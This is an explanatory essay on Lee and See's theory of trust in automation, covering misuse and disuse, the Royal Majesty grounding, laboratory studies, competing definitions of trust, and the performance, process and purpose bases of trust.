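# Lee and See's purpose, process and performance model of trust in automation

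## Why a theory of trust in automation was needed

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, study trust in automation to understand why people sometimes rely on an automated system that is failing and at other times refuse one that would have helped them. In 2004 the industrial engineers John D. Lee and Katrina A. See argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides people's reliance on automation without fully determining it. They also argued that trust is based on three kinds of information: what the automation does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose).

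Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". This broad definition includes autopilots, factory controllers and document retrieval systems, but not paper charts or hand tools, which do nothing until someone uses them.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See take the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse means relying on automation when one should not, and disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley had equated misuse with overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Lee and See add that misuse happens when people unknowingly violate an assumption on which the automation depends. For simplicity, they treat reliance as all or nothing, though they acknowledge that real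 systems have many modes and that people often rely on them to varying degrees.

Lee and See's first example of misuse is an air crash whose details are uncertain. In one sentence, they describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take over even as it crashed the aircraft. They give no date or place and cite only an Aviation Week article of 30 January 1995, *Airbus Seeks to Keep Pilot, New Technology in Harmony*. Seven months earlier, an Airbus A330 had crashed at Toulouse during an autopilot test. According to *The A330 Flight-Test Accident in Toulouse*, the aircraft rolled sharply while breaking off a landing approach, and Airbus's chief test pilot did not recover it in time. That sounds like the event Lee and See had in mind, although they name an A320. An A320 did crash near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, and MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review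 of research on complacency, cites a writer who blamed that accident on pilots' overconfidence in automation. Lee and See's example makes clear what misuse is, but it is poor evidence of how misuse comes about.

*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage of a cruise ship that ran aground near Nantucket. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The autopilot could no longer correct for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed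 the ship off its track, and at 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The ship drifted for longer than the 24 hours Lee and See report. The receiver first lost its satellite data at 12:52 on 9 June, roughly thirty-three and a half hours before the grounding. The NTSB faults the crew for missing the error for "more than 34 hours", apparently counting from departure.

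Several experienced officers missed the error for so long, in clear weather and calm seas, partly because of the equipment. When the GPS receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second and then showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The officers counted on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also doing dead reckoning, from the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions always agreed and the alarm stayed silent. On the master's orders, the officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation receiver, the Loran-C, was working properly, and the NTSB concluded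 that regular comparison with it would have exposed the error.

The officers also had evidence from outside the ship, but they were, in the NTSB's phrase, "sailing the map display". The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected a buoy and assumed it was that buoy, without confirming it by eye. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes do not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer did nothing about either report.

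Some of this was carelessness, but the GPS had served the ship well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from that record that they no longer needed a second source. The agency's finding of probable cause listed their overreliance on automation along with the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the cues he had. The officers had good grounds for trusting the GPS at noon on 9 June, but an hour later they no longer had them, and very little on the bridge showed the change.

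Disuse seldom leads to an accident inquiry, so it is less well documented. Lee and See cite the field studies of Shoshana Zuboff, who reported in 1988 that some paper mill operators had rejected automatic controllers and that the mills lost part of the benefit as a result. Zuboff also found that operators who had already been around computer systems trusted and accepted them more, which suggests that acceptance depended on more than the quality of the controllers.

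According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault. Only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. An operator who learns to ignore such an alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the real one. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people who remain. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse.

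### Why reliability did not predict use

By the end of the 1990s, research suggested that how well automation works does not by itself explain whether people use it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summed up the research as showing that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. Parasuraman and Riley had listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on use, and had warned that use is difficult to predict because these influences interact and individuals differ so much.

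Several experiments that Lee and See collected show the difficulty. In a 1993 study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well, so reliability cannot explain their preference. Thackray and Touchstone found in 1989 that people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people who also had other tasks, and whose automation was highly reliable, did much worse. Later experimenters tested whether this was because the participants were novices or because the failures were unrealistically frequent. They found the same result with experienced pilots in one study and with rare failures in another.

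Questionnaires were no better at predicting behavior. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested a scale that measures how complacent a person is about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of the failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Researchers also disagreed about how unreliable a system must become before people's trust in it drops steeply, with estimates ranging from 90% reliability down to 60%.

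Lee and See call such findings "seemingly conflicting" because they expected much of the conflict to disappear once researchers took account of what people believed about the automation, how they felt about it and what else they had to do. Trust looked like a good candidate for the missing variable because managers rely on it when they cannot watch every employee or write a procedure for every contingency. An operator whose automation is too complex to understand fully is in much the same position. There was also evidence that people respond to computers socially. In one line of research, dominant people tended to prefer software that gave firm instructions, while submissive people tended to prefer software that made suggestions.

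The idea predates Lee and See's 2004 model. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might mediate between people and automation as it does between people. He returned to the point in 1984 with Robert Hennessy in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, which describes supervisory control as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Bonnie Muir developed the suggestion into a theory of trust between humans and machines in 1987, then tested it in the laboratory. *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), which she wrote with Neville Moray, reports two experiments that found, among other things, that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Lee and Moray had already named performance, process and purpose as the general bases of trust in 1992, and these are now the best-known part of the 2004 model.

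### The pasteurisation plant

Much of this evidence came from microworlds, which are simplified versions of real systems that keep the essential elements but remove enough complexity to allow a controlled experiment. A driving simulator is one example. The most important microworld for this theory is a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which an operator oversees the heating of a liquid to make it safe.

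Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with a simulated plant for his doctorate, which Moray supervised. Operators chose which functions to leave to the plant's three automatic controllers and which to run by hand. Some faults were temporary and others lasted. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared those ratings with what they chose to automate. In the last experiment, he also tracked which information they consulted. In the study that Lee and Moray published in 1992, operators rated their trust on three scales, one for each of the proposed bases of trust.

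In the simulated plant, the experimenter has a rating of trust and a record of reliance from the same session, knows exactly when the fault began, and can watch trust change over the following trials. No accident report can provide this information. After the Royal Majesty accident, investigators had to infer the officers' trust from testimony and from what the officers had failed to do.

The plant also lends itself to variations. In 2000 Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they took to be a second operator. The "operator" was the same automatic controller, so any difference in how people delegated had to come from what they believed about their partner. The task is still in use: Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, trained undergraduates on a simulated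 pasteuriser to repeat Muir and Moray's work. (This is a different Lee.)

Laboratory studies may misrepresent trust at work, because a student running a simulated plant has no career, cargo or passengers to lose and has used the automation for only a few sessions, whereas a ship's officer has used it for years. Lee and See accept part of this objection. They write that some trust grows out of long experience and dealings with colleagues, and that laboratory data on it may not carry over to real workplaces. They also point out that field studies of autopilots, ship navigation and process plants have found trust to be important. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that trust is a laboratory artefact, but a weaker one on questions of size and speed, such as how far trust drops after a fault, because those numbers come largely from microworlds.

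### The 2004 review and its model

Lee and See's paper, published in the spring 2004 issue of the journal *Human Factors*, is a narrative review that presents a conceptual model. They set out to write the first integrative review of trust and reliance on automation, to connect the subject with research on trust between people, and to resolve the conflicting findings. The review draws on organisational research, sociology, the psychology of close relationships and neurology as well as human factors. Lee and See argued for an interpretation of this work and did not run a new experiment or pool the results statistically, as a meta-analysis would.

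A narrative review suited studies that had measured different things in different settings, but it leaves the model with uneven support. Many experiments had studied how faults affect trust. Lee and See say that very little research had examined the influence of personality, organisation and culture on trust in automation, and for these factors they rely on findings about trust between people.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, distinct from the beliefs behind it and from the act of relying. An officer can trust a GPS receiver and still check the Loran-C. The beliefs come from information about performance, process and purpose, which may concern a whole system or a single mode. The Royal Majesty's officers had years of information about the performance of their GPS, but they knew much less about its process and probably did not realise that their alarm could fail in the way it did.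 People turn such information into trust by reasoning about it, matching it to a category or rule they already know, and responding to it emotionally.

The resulting trust may or may not match what the automation can do. Lee and See describe this match by its calibration (whether the level of trust matches the level of capability), resolution (how finely trust varies with differences in capability) and specificity (how closely trust follows particular functions and moments). Trust helps form an intention to rely on the automation, and the person acts on that intention if time and circumstances allow. Relying on the automation changes what the person sees of it, which in turn changes their trust. Reputation, gossip, organisational structure, culture and a person's general readiness to trust all influence this loop from outside. Designers influence it mainly through the display, because operators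 can seldom observe the automation directly.

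## Trust as an attitude, distinct from belief, intention and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of trust.

### The definition, word by word

An attitude, in this sense, is an evaluation of what one believes about something, and it involves feeling as well as information. It inclines a person towards some actions and away from others. Two operators may share the belief that a controller fails once in fifty trials but differ in attitude, because one is comfortable with that failure rate and the other is not.

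Some psychologists have treated trust as a personality trait. In 1967, Julian Rotter developed a questionnaire to measure people's general readiness to trust others. When people took it again seven months later, their two scores correlated at 0.56, so the trait is moderately stable. Lee and See accept that this disposition exists and affects behaviour, but they side with the majority of researchers, who see trust as an attitude that depends on what the trusted party has done before and what the truster has heard about it. The general disposition matters most at the start, when people know little about the trusted party.

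People who trust readily are not especially gullible, and one study found them better than others at predicting who would prove trustworthy. Lee and See suggest that such people may also be better at adjusting their trust to what automation can do. This could explain the odd result that high scorers on the complacency scale caught more of the automation's failures than low scorers did, but they offer it only as an idea worth investigating.

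The agent can be a person or automation, as long as it "actively interacts with the environment" on someone's behalf. A climber who says she trusts her rope uses the word in another sense, because the rope only holds her.

The goals belong to the person who trusts. An autopilot that holds altitude perfectly deserves a pilot's trust for that task, but not for avoiding a storm it cannot detect. The reference to goals also separates trust from predictability. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees can predict how this boss will react to bad news, so they will not risk delivering any.

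Uncertainty means that the agent might fail, and vulnerability means that the person will lose something if it does. Lee and See therefore expect trust to matter less in stable organisations that follow set procedures.

### Why trust is the attitude and not the act

By 2004 researchers were using "trust" to mean several different things. Some meant an expectation. Rotter wrote of expecting that one can rely on another's word or promise, and Bernard Barber wrote in 1983 of expecting people to do their jobs competently and, where they have a duty of care, to put others' interests above their own. Others, including Mayer and colleagues, meant a willingness to do something. Still others meant an outcome, the exposed position people are in once they depend on somebody.

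Lee and See sort this out with a framework that the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed in the 1970s to explain how attitudes lead to behaviour. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers disagree about whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour.
2. These four things form a chain. Beliefs supply the information for attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow.
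3. Other factors act on the later links. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on all affect what a person intends to do, and a shortage of time can stop her from doing it.
4. If "trust" is the name of the intention or the behaviour, researchers will confuse the effects of trust with the effects of these other factors.
5. So "trust" should be the name of the attitude.

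The distinction between trust and reliance matters a great deal in the laboratory. Suppose an operator in the simulated pasteurisation plant switches a pump from automatic to manual control. She may have stopped trusting the controller, or she may trust it as much as before but have become confident that she can do better by hand. An experimenter who equates trust with reliance would record a loss of trust in both cases, and in the second would look for a fault in a controller that the operator never doubted. Lee's separate ratings of trust and self-confidence avoid this problem.

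The argument works well against identifying trust with behaviour and fairly well against identifying it with intention, but much less well against identifying it with belief. Beliefs also come before workload and time pressure have their effect, so an experimenter who measured only beliefs would avoid the same confusion. The remaining reason for calling trust an attitude is that it involves feeling, but the definition fits this a little awkwardly. "That an agent will help" describes something a person expects to happen, and an expectation is usually a kind of belief. When Lee and See sum up the earlier definitions, they write of "an expectancy or an attitude" as if the two were much the same.

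People tend to feel good about a machine that they expect to work. But a passenger can know how safe flying is, fully expect to land on time, and still be terrified. He trusts the aircraft according to the wording of Lee and See's definition, but probably not according to the account of attitudes behind it. A questionnaire that measures only how likely he thinks the aircraft is to arrive safely will miss his fear.

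### Willingness to be vulnerable

Fishbein and Ajzen's chain separates the four things but does not settle which of them to call "trust". Mayer and colleagues used the name for the intention. They define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This was the most widely used definition when Lee and See wrote their review. They counted 203 citations of Mayer and colleagues' 1995 article by April 2003, far more than for any other work on trust.

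Both definitions keep trust separate from behaviour. Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to take a risk, which they distinguish from actually taking it. The definitions differ on whether trust requires only a favourable view of the agent or also a readiness to act on that view.

Another difference matters more when the agent is a machine. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, or by their own will. Few pilots see an autopilot that way, and a chatbot might qualify only for users who think it has a will. Lee and See drop this condition, so their definition can cover trust in a pump controller even if nobody thinks the controller has a will.

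Mayer and colleagues also require the truster to recognise the risk. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. People are confident when they do not consider the alternatives, as when they leave home every morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose one course over another knowing that they may be disappointed. By this standard, if it did not occur to the officers of the Royal Majesty that their GPS position could be wrong, they were confident in the receiver but did not trust it. Lee and See require the situation to be uncertain and the person to be vulnerable, but they do not require the person to notice the risk. This is an advantage for studying misuse, since some of the worst cases involve a risk that nobody was thinking about.

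In *Trust Us* (2024), Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen of Sandia National Laboratories try to combine the two definitions. They rename Lee and See's attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep the word "trust" for the intention. In their model, a person weighs perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk and either trusts the AI or does not. They use "risk" unusually, to mean the gains and losses the person expects if she does not use the AI.

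Wisniewski and colleagues give the example of a driver who has left plenty of time for her usual commute on the interstate. Her outdated navigation system suggests local roads instead. She will most likely arrive slightly early on the interstate, but on the local roads she may be early or late, depending on how many other drivers take them, so she should ignore the suggestion. She might still follow it, even with an accurate view of the navigation system, because she has too little confidence in her own ability to find the best route. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot judge whether trust is appropriate just by comparing perceived trustworthiness with actual trustworthiness, as Lee and See do.

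This is correct about the decision to rely, and Lee and See would probably not object, since in their model too, trust combines with perceived risk and self-confidence before the person forms an intention. It is less convincing as a criticism of their idea of appropriate trust. The driver judges the navigation system accurately but is mistaken about herself. Calling her trust inappropriate would lead a designer to try to correct her opinion of the system rather than her opinion of herself.

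The merger also changes Mayer and colleagues' model. In that model, people compare their trust, which is already a willingness, with the risk they perceive, and the comparison determines whether they act. Wisniewski and colleagues move the comparison one step earlier, so that it produces the willingness. They do this partly by inserting "perceived trustworthiness" in brackets after "trust" when they quote Mayer and colleagues. The resulting model is clear and gives experimenters separate things to measure, but it is a third position and not simply the other two combined.

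### Cases where trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See write that operators sometimes lack the time to engage automation they trust. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot and intend to engage it, but face an emergency that leaves no time to do so. Defining trust as a behaviour would wrongly imply that this pilot does not trust the autopilot. The case does not favour Lee and See's definition over the one from Mayer and colleagues, though, because the pilot is also willing to depend on the autopilot.

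A pilot can trust an autopilot without intending to use it. Suppose the pilot has plenty of time, but setting up the autopilot for a two-minute manoeuvre is more trouble than flying it by hand. Lee and See's definition fits this case because it treats trust as an attitude. Someone who defines trust as willingness has to add that the pilot would be willing if the set-up were less trouble, and trust so defined is much like an attitude.

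An employee may use an AI tool every day, despite distrusting it, because her manager orders her to. Going by its usage figures, the company counts her as a satisfied adopter. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. That manager removes the danger, so the employee can cooperate without making himself vulnerable. The manager who imposes the AI tool offers no such protection, and the employee may well get the blame if the tool makes a mistake. Whether she is "willing" to be vulnerable is debatable, since she agreed under pressure, but she clearly distrusts the tool. Lee and See's definition is therefore easier to apply here, because it treats trust as an attitude, and by that definition she relies on the tool without trusting it. Her distrust may still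 show in how she works, such as by checking every output before passing it on.

Lee and See's definition is harder to apply to a user with nothing at stake. Suppose someone tries out a route planner on a free afternoon, looks up a few journeys she will never make, and decides that it is very good. Lee and See write that trust is not involved where a person does not depend on the agent for anything related to her goals, so she has a high opinion of the planner but does not yet trust it. The next morning she has a train to catch, and the same opinion now counts as trust, which sounds odd. One could avoid the oddity by saying that she trusted the planner all along, in the sense that she expected it to help if she ever needed it, but this definition is looser than Lee and See's.

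This matters in practice because many participants in experiments are in her position. Mayer and colleagues cite an argument from 1970 that a proper study of trust needs meaningful incentives and participants who know they are taking a risk. If a student has nothing to lose when a simulated pump fails, a rating of "trust" may record only an opinion about the pump.

### The folk-model objection

Some critics doubt that concepts of this kind explain anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that their own field relies too readily on "folk models", everyday ideas about the mind that researchers treat as scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency among people who work with automation. They say that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specifics that researchers could measure, that no evidence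 can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they weren't designed for.

An accident illustrates the first charge. The officers are said to have failed to check the ship's position because they were complacent, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they failed to check it. The explanation is just as circular if we say that they "trusted the GPS too much". Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

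Neither the abstract of Dekker and Hollnagel's article nor any title in its reference list mentions trust. But in a 2008 reply, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended trust in automation, along with mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They attributed the attack on all three notions jointly to that article and a 2002 article by Dekker and David Woods. They answered that a large body of experiments supports each notion and that researchers can specify how to measure all three.

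In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) rejects the idea that operational definitions solve the problem. He argues that a concept in human factors has to represent something in the world, whereas mathematics only has to be consistent with itself. He also repeats the engineering psychologist John Flach's warning that models of this type are circular, and applies it to a 2010 model that links complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness.

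The charge of circularity is justified when an investigator infers overtrust from the accident that overtrust is supposed to explain. The experiments with the pasteurisation plant avoid this problem because their evidence of trust came from ratings, not from the behaviour itself. Muir and Moray could have found no link between trust and monitoring, so their claim was open to refutation. Researchers can also test whether a fault changes behaviour through trust or by some other route. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were therefore right that trust can be measured and studied. Measurement alone does not show that the rating reflects a cause of the behaviour, however, and Dekker's complaint about operational definitions is fair on this point.

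The charge that nothing can refute the theory is harder to dismiss, and the chain from belief to behaviour strengthens it in one respect. Since trust only guides reliance, an operator may trust a controller and still not use it. A defender of the theory can then attribute the result to the operator's workload, self-confidence or the effort involved. Unless the experimenter also measured those factors, no result can refute the theory. Poornikoo and Øvergård (2023), in *Model evaluation in human factors and ergonomics (HFE) sciences*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing models of trust in automation against a set of criteria. They find that conceptual models are useful for identifying causes but hard to turn into measurements, and therefore hard to test. Computational models are easier to test and predict better, but each includes only some of the causes.

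If researchers looked only at performance, as Dekker and Hollnagel propose, they could not distinguish the employee who uses the AI tool under orders from a colleague who uses it just as much because she trusts it. They would see the difference only when the manager withdrew the order and the first employee stopped using the tool.

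## Performance, process and purpose: what trust rests on

Lee and See call the information that supports trust its basis, and they divide it into three kinds: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was developed). They match these, in order, with ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) identified in earlier writing on trust between people.

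Adaptive cruise control holds the speed a driver sets but slows the car down behind slower traffic. Suppose a driver has used it for six months, nearly always on the motorway.

### What it does, how it works and why it exists

Performance is the "current and historical operation of the automation", including its reliability, predictability and ability. For this driver, it is mainly the braking record. The car has slowed smoothly behind other vehicles several hundred times, and twice it braked later than she would have liked, both times behind a motorcycle. Performance is judged against the operator's own goals, so the same record can be good for one person and poor for another. A driver in a hurry might complain that the car leaves too large a gap and others keep cutting in.

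The counterpart of performance in people is ability, which Mayer and colleagues define as the skills and characteristics that let someone have influence "within some specific domain". In their example, a firm would trust an employee with great technical skill to do analysis but not to make the first call to an important customer. The driver's record is just as limited, since it covers only how the car brakes on motorways.

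Process is the degree to which the automation's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Suppose the car's radar measures the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing, and a controller brakes or accelerates to keep a two-second gap. The designers made the controller ignore objects that were already stationary when the radar detected them, because otherwise the car would brake for road signs. A driver who knows this can predict that the car may not brake for a stopped lorry. She could not have learned that from six months of smooth braking in which she never came up behind one.

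Integrity is the human counterpart of process. For Mayer and colleagues, people have integrity if they adhere to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Judging a person's integrity is like judging an algorithm because both shift attention from particular actions to the lasting characteristics that explain them. I may expect a colleague to keep a secret next week because of the sort of person she is, and a driver may expect the car to brake because of the sort of controller it has. Consistency is not enough in either case. A person may be consistently self-serving, as Mayer and colleagues point out, and a controller may follow its rule perfectly on a road where the rule is wrong. The analogy is weaker for other parts of integrity, such as a strong sense of justice, which a cruise controller cannot have.

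Purpose is the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. Suppose the designers meant the cruise control to be a convenience on motorways and similar fast roads, not protection against collisions. If the driver keeps it on through a village, she loses this reason for trusting it, even though the car and its record haven't changed.

Purpose corresponds to benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues define as the extent to which the truster believes that someone wants to do her good, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions. Whether operators can trust it on this basis will often depend on whether anyone has told them what the designers intended.

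Lee and See introduce the bases of trust as kinds of information but then define process and purpose as matters of degree. A driver who learns about the stopped lorry has more process information but less reason to trust the car. Telling people more about how a system works therefore does not necessarily increase their trust in how it works.

Air traffic controllers seem to have based their trust in one alert on more than its performance record. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review on air traffic management, describes a survey of controllers who valued reliability highly in new systems. They had nevertheless come to accept and rely on an alert for aircraft on conflicting courses, despite its known reliability problems. The review concludes that controllers will trust automation if they understand its limitations and can clearly see its benefits. In Lee and See's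 terms, such trust rests on knowledge of process and purpose as well as performance. The conclusion is plausible, though the controllers' acceptance of the alert is not direct evidence of what they based their trust on.

### Attributional abstraction and level of detail

Lee and See place information about automation on two axes, one of which they call "attributional abstraction". In psychology, an attribution explains someone's behaviour by causes that cannot be seen, such as character or motive. This axis runs from what the automation visibly does, through the mechanism that produces this behaviour, to the intention behind the mechanism.

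The idea has a precedent in research on couples. In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) measured trust with a three-part questionnaire. Predictability concerns how consistent a partner's specific behaviour has been. Dependability concerns the partner's character, and one item is about whether the partner can be relied on to keep promises. Faith concerns whether the partner will be caring and responsive in an uncertain future, and a typical item is about feeling secure with the partner when "facing unknown new situations".

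For couples, the more abstract information on this scale is also harder to observe. With machines, the abstract information is sometimes the easiest to get. A new car owner can learn the purpose of cruise control from the manual months before she has seen enough of its braking to judge its performance. This affects the order in which the bases of trust matter, but not the scale, which classifies information by what it is about rather than how soon people get it.

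The other axis is level of detail, which concerns what the person is trusting. For automation, Lee and See list the whole system, a function, a sub-function and a mode. For people, they cite a similar range from trust in human nature and institutions, through trust in one's circle of acquaintances, to trust in a particular partner. Crossing the two axes gives a grid. With three of the levels filled in for the imaginary car, it might look like this:

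| Level of detail | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole driver-assistance system | One fault warning in six months | Several functions share the same radar and camera | To make long journeys less tiring |
| Adaptive cruise control | Smooth braking behind cars, late braking behind two motorcycles | Radar measures the gap and a controller keeps it at two seconds | Motorways and similar fast roads |
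| Stop-and-go mode | Moved off too abruptly in one queue | Follows the vehicle ahead to a halt and restarts when it moves | Motorway queues, but not town streets with pedestrians |

The grid helps to identify exactly what a person doubts. A driver who disliked the abrupt start in the queue has learned something about the performance of one mode. She may have no reason to think worse of the car's braking at speed, let alone of the designers' intentions. If she switches off the whole system, she has let her doubt about one entry in the grid reduce her trust in all the others.

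Lee and See treat the levels as separate because research on people had found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. In a study they cite, Tan and Tan (2000) found that employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depends on how supportive and just they think it is. This supports Lee and See's claim that the levels are distinct, but it also suggests that the three headings may describe some levels better than others, in which case using the same columns for every row of the grid oversimplifies.

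### Sorting fourteen earlier works

To show that the three bases cover what others had written about trust, Lee and See list the grounds for trust named in 14 earlier works and put each ground under one of their headings. The works come from very different fields. Barber wrote about trust in society, Rempel and colleagues about couples, Zuboff about workers adapting to computers, and Mayer and colleagues about organisations. Mishra (1996) combined a literature review with interviews with 33 managers. Lee and See sort these five as follows:

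| Work | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Competence | Persistence | Fiduciary responsibility |
| Rempel and colleagues | Reliability | Dependability | Faith |
| Zuboff | Trial-and-error experience | Understanding | Leap of faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Mishra | Competency, reliability | Openness | Concern |

These rows are among the best fits in the table. Only seven of the 14 works have an entry under all three headings. Another five have entries for performance and purpose but none for process, including Hovland, Janis and Kelley's 1953 studies of persuasion, which named expertise and the motivation to lie. The full table therefore gives good support to the idea that people care about competence and motives, but less to the idea that process is a third factor of equal standing.

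The process heading also covers the most varied items. It includes integrity, openness and discreetness, as well as accessibility and availability, which Jennings named in 1967. Whether a manager is available has little to do with how an algorithm works. Some assignments also look arbitrary. Lee and See put tactfulness under process and congeniality under performance, although both items come from a 1993 study by Moorman and colleagues. They state no rule for assigning items and do not report asking anyone else to sort them independently.

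Others had sorted some of the same material differently. In 1993, Sitkin and Roth named "value congruence", the fit between an employee's values and those of the organisation. Lee and See put it under purpose, the counterpart of benevolence, whereas Mayer and colleagues had discussed it under integrity, the counterpart of process. Bonnie Muir's arrangement differed even more. In 1994 she made a table with Barber's three expectations as the rows and the three stages of Rempel and colleagues as the columns, so that each expectation could go with each stage. Lee and See line the two lists up side by side. Muir's table has a place for a driver's faith in her car's competence, such as a belief that it will brake well in snow although she has never tried it. It is not obvious where this belief would go in Lee and See's table, which puts competence under performance and faith under purpose.

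Some grounds for trust fit none of the three bases. In an earlier table of 23 works compiled by Mayer and colleagues, one of Dasgupta's entries is a credible threat of punishment. Someone might likewise trust a carmaker because a dangerous fault would lead to lawsuits, without thinking the maker especially skilled, principled or kind. Lee and See's table does not include Dasgupta. The air traffic review lists seven attributes that Thomas Sheridan proposed in 1988 as causes of trust in machines: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness and dependence. Five of these are fairly easy to sort, but familiarity and dependence are harder because they describe the operator's relationship to the machine more than the machine itself. Lee and See could fairly reply that they meant to classify only the characteristics of the trusted party, but then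 the three bases are not a complete list of reasons for trusting.

The table is therefore a classification, not a finding. Lee and Moray had already chosen the three headings in 1992, and Lee and See write only that the headings can "summarize" the earlier characteristics. That claim has some support, since researchers who studied persuasion, marriage and paper mills came up with overlapping lists. Mayer and colleagues also note that Aristotle thought a speaker's credibility rested on intelligence, character and goodwill. Researchers can separately use statistics to test whether people distinguish the three bases when they rate a machine.

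### Reliability, dependability and predictability

Performance and process are hardest to tell apart when the terms for them are everyday words. Lee and See count reliability as performance and dependability as process, but few people could say how a reliable car differs from a dependable one.

Lee and See's sources use "reliability" and "consistency" differently. The first level of trust in the 1985 questionnaire is predictability, which Lee and See replace with "reliability" in their table. Forty years later, Rempel's *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* uses "Reliability" for the middle level, which concerns a partner's stable dispositions. Mayer and colleagues, in their remark on Aristotle, also treat reliability as part of character. "Consistency" belongs to predictability in the questionnaire, but Lee and See use it to explain dependability and put it under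 process in their table.

Lee and See use "predictability" in more than one sense. They include it in their definition of performance, but classify it as process when it appears in the list from Jennings. The confusion is understandable because people can predict a machine in two ways. A driver may expect her car to slow down because it always has, or because she knows the rule it follows. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) link prediction to understanding. In the account they take from Muir, the operator first builds an accurate mental model of the system, which lets her understand and predict its behaviour. They also call two of the three-stage definitions of trust "somewhat overlapping".

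The distinction between performance and process is still worth keeping. One way to draw it is to ask whether someone could check a claim against a complete log of the car's behaviour. "It braked late behind two motorcycles" can be checked this way, so it is about performance. "It ignores objects that were stationary from the start" is about process, and a log might never reveal it. If the manufacturer replaced the control software overnight, the log would still be an accurate history, but what the driver knew about the car's method might now be false. "Dependable" falls between the two, since it usually means that someone has drawn a conclusion from the log about what produced it.

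### Two meanings of purpose

Process and purpose also overlap, because Lee and See's definition of process includes suitability for the situation. Adaptive cruise control on a winding lane may fail to detect the car ahead in every bend, which is a process problem, and the lane is also outside the range of roads the system was intended for, which concerns purpose. The two problems often coincide because designers rule out roads on which their method fails. But a manufacturer might approve a feature only for motorways for legal reasons, although it works equally well on other fast roads, or might approve it for roads on which it works badly.

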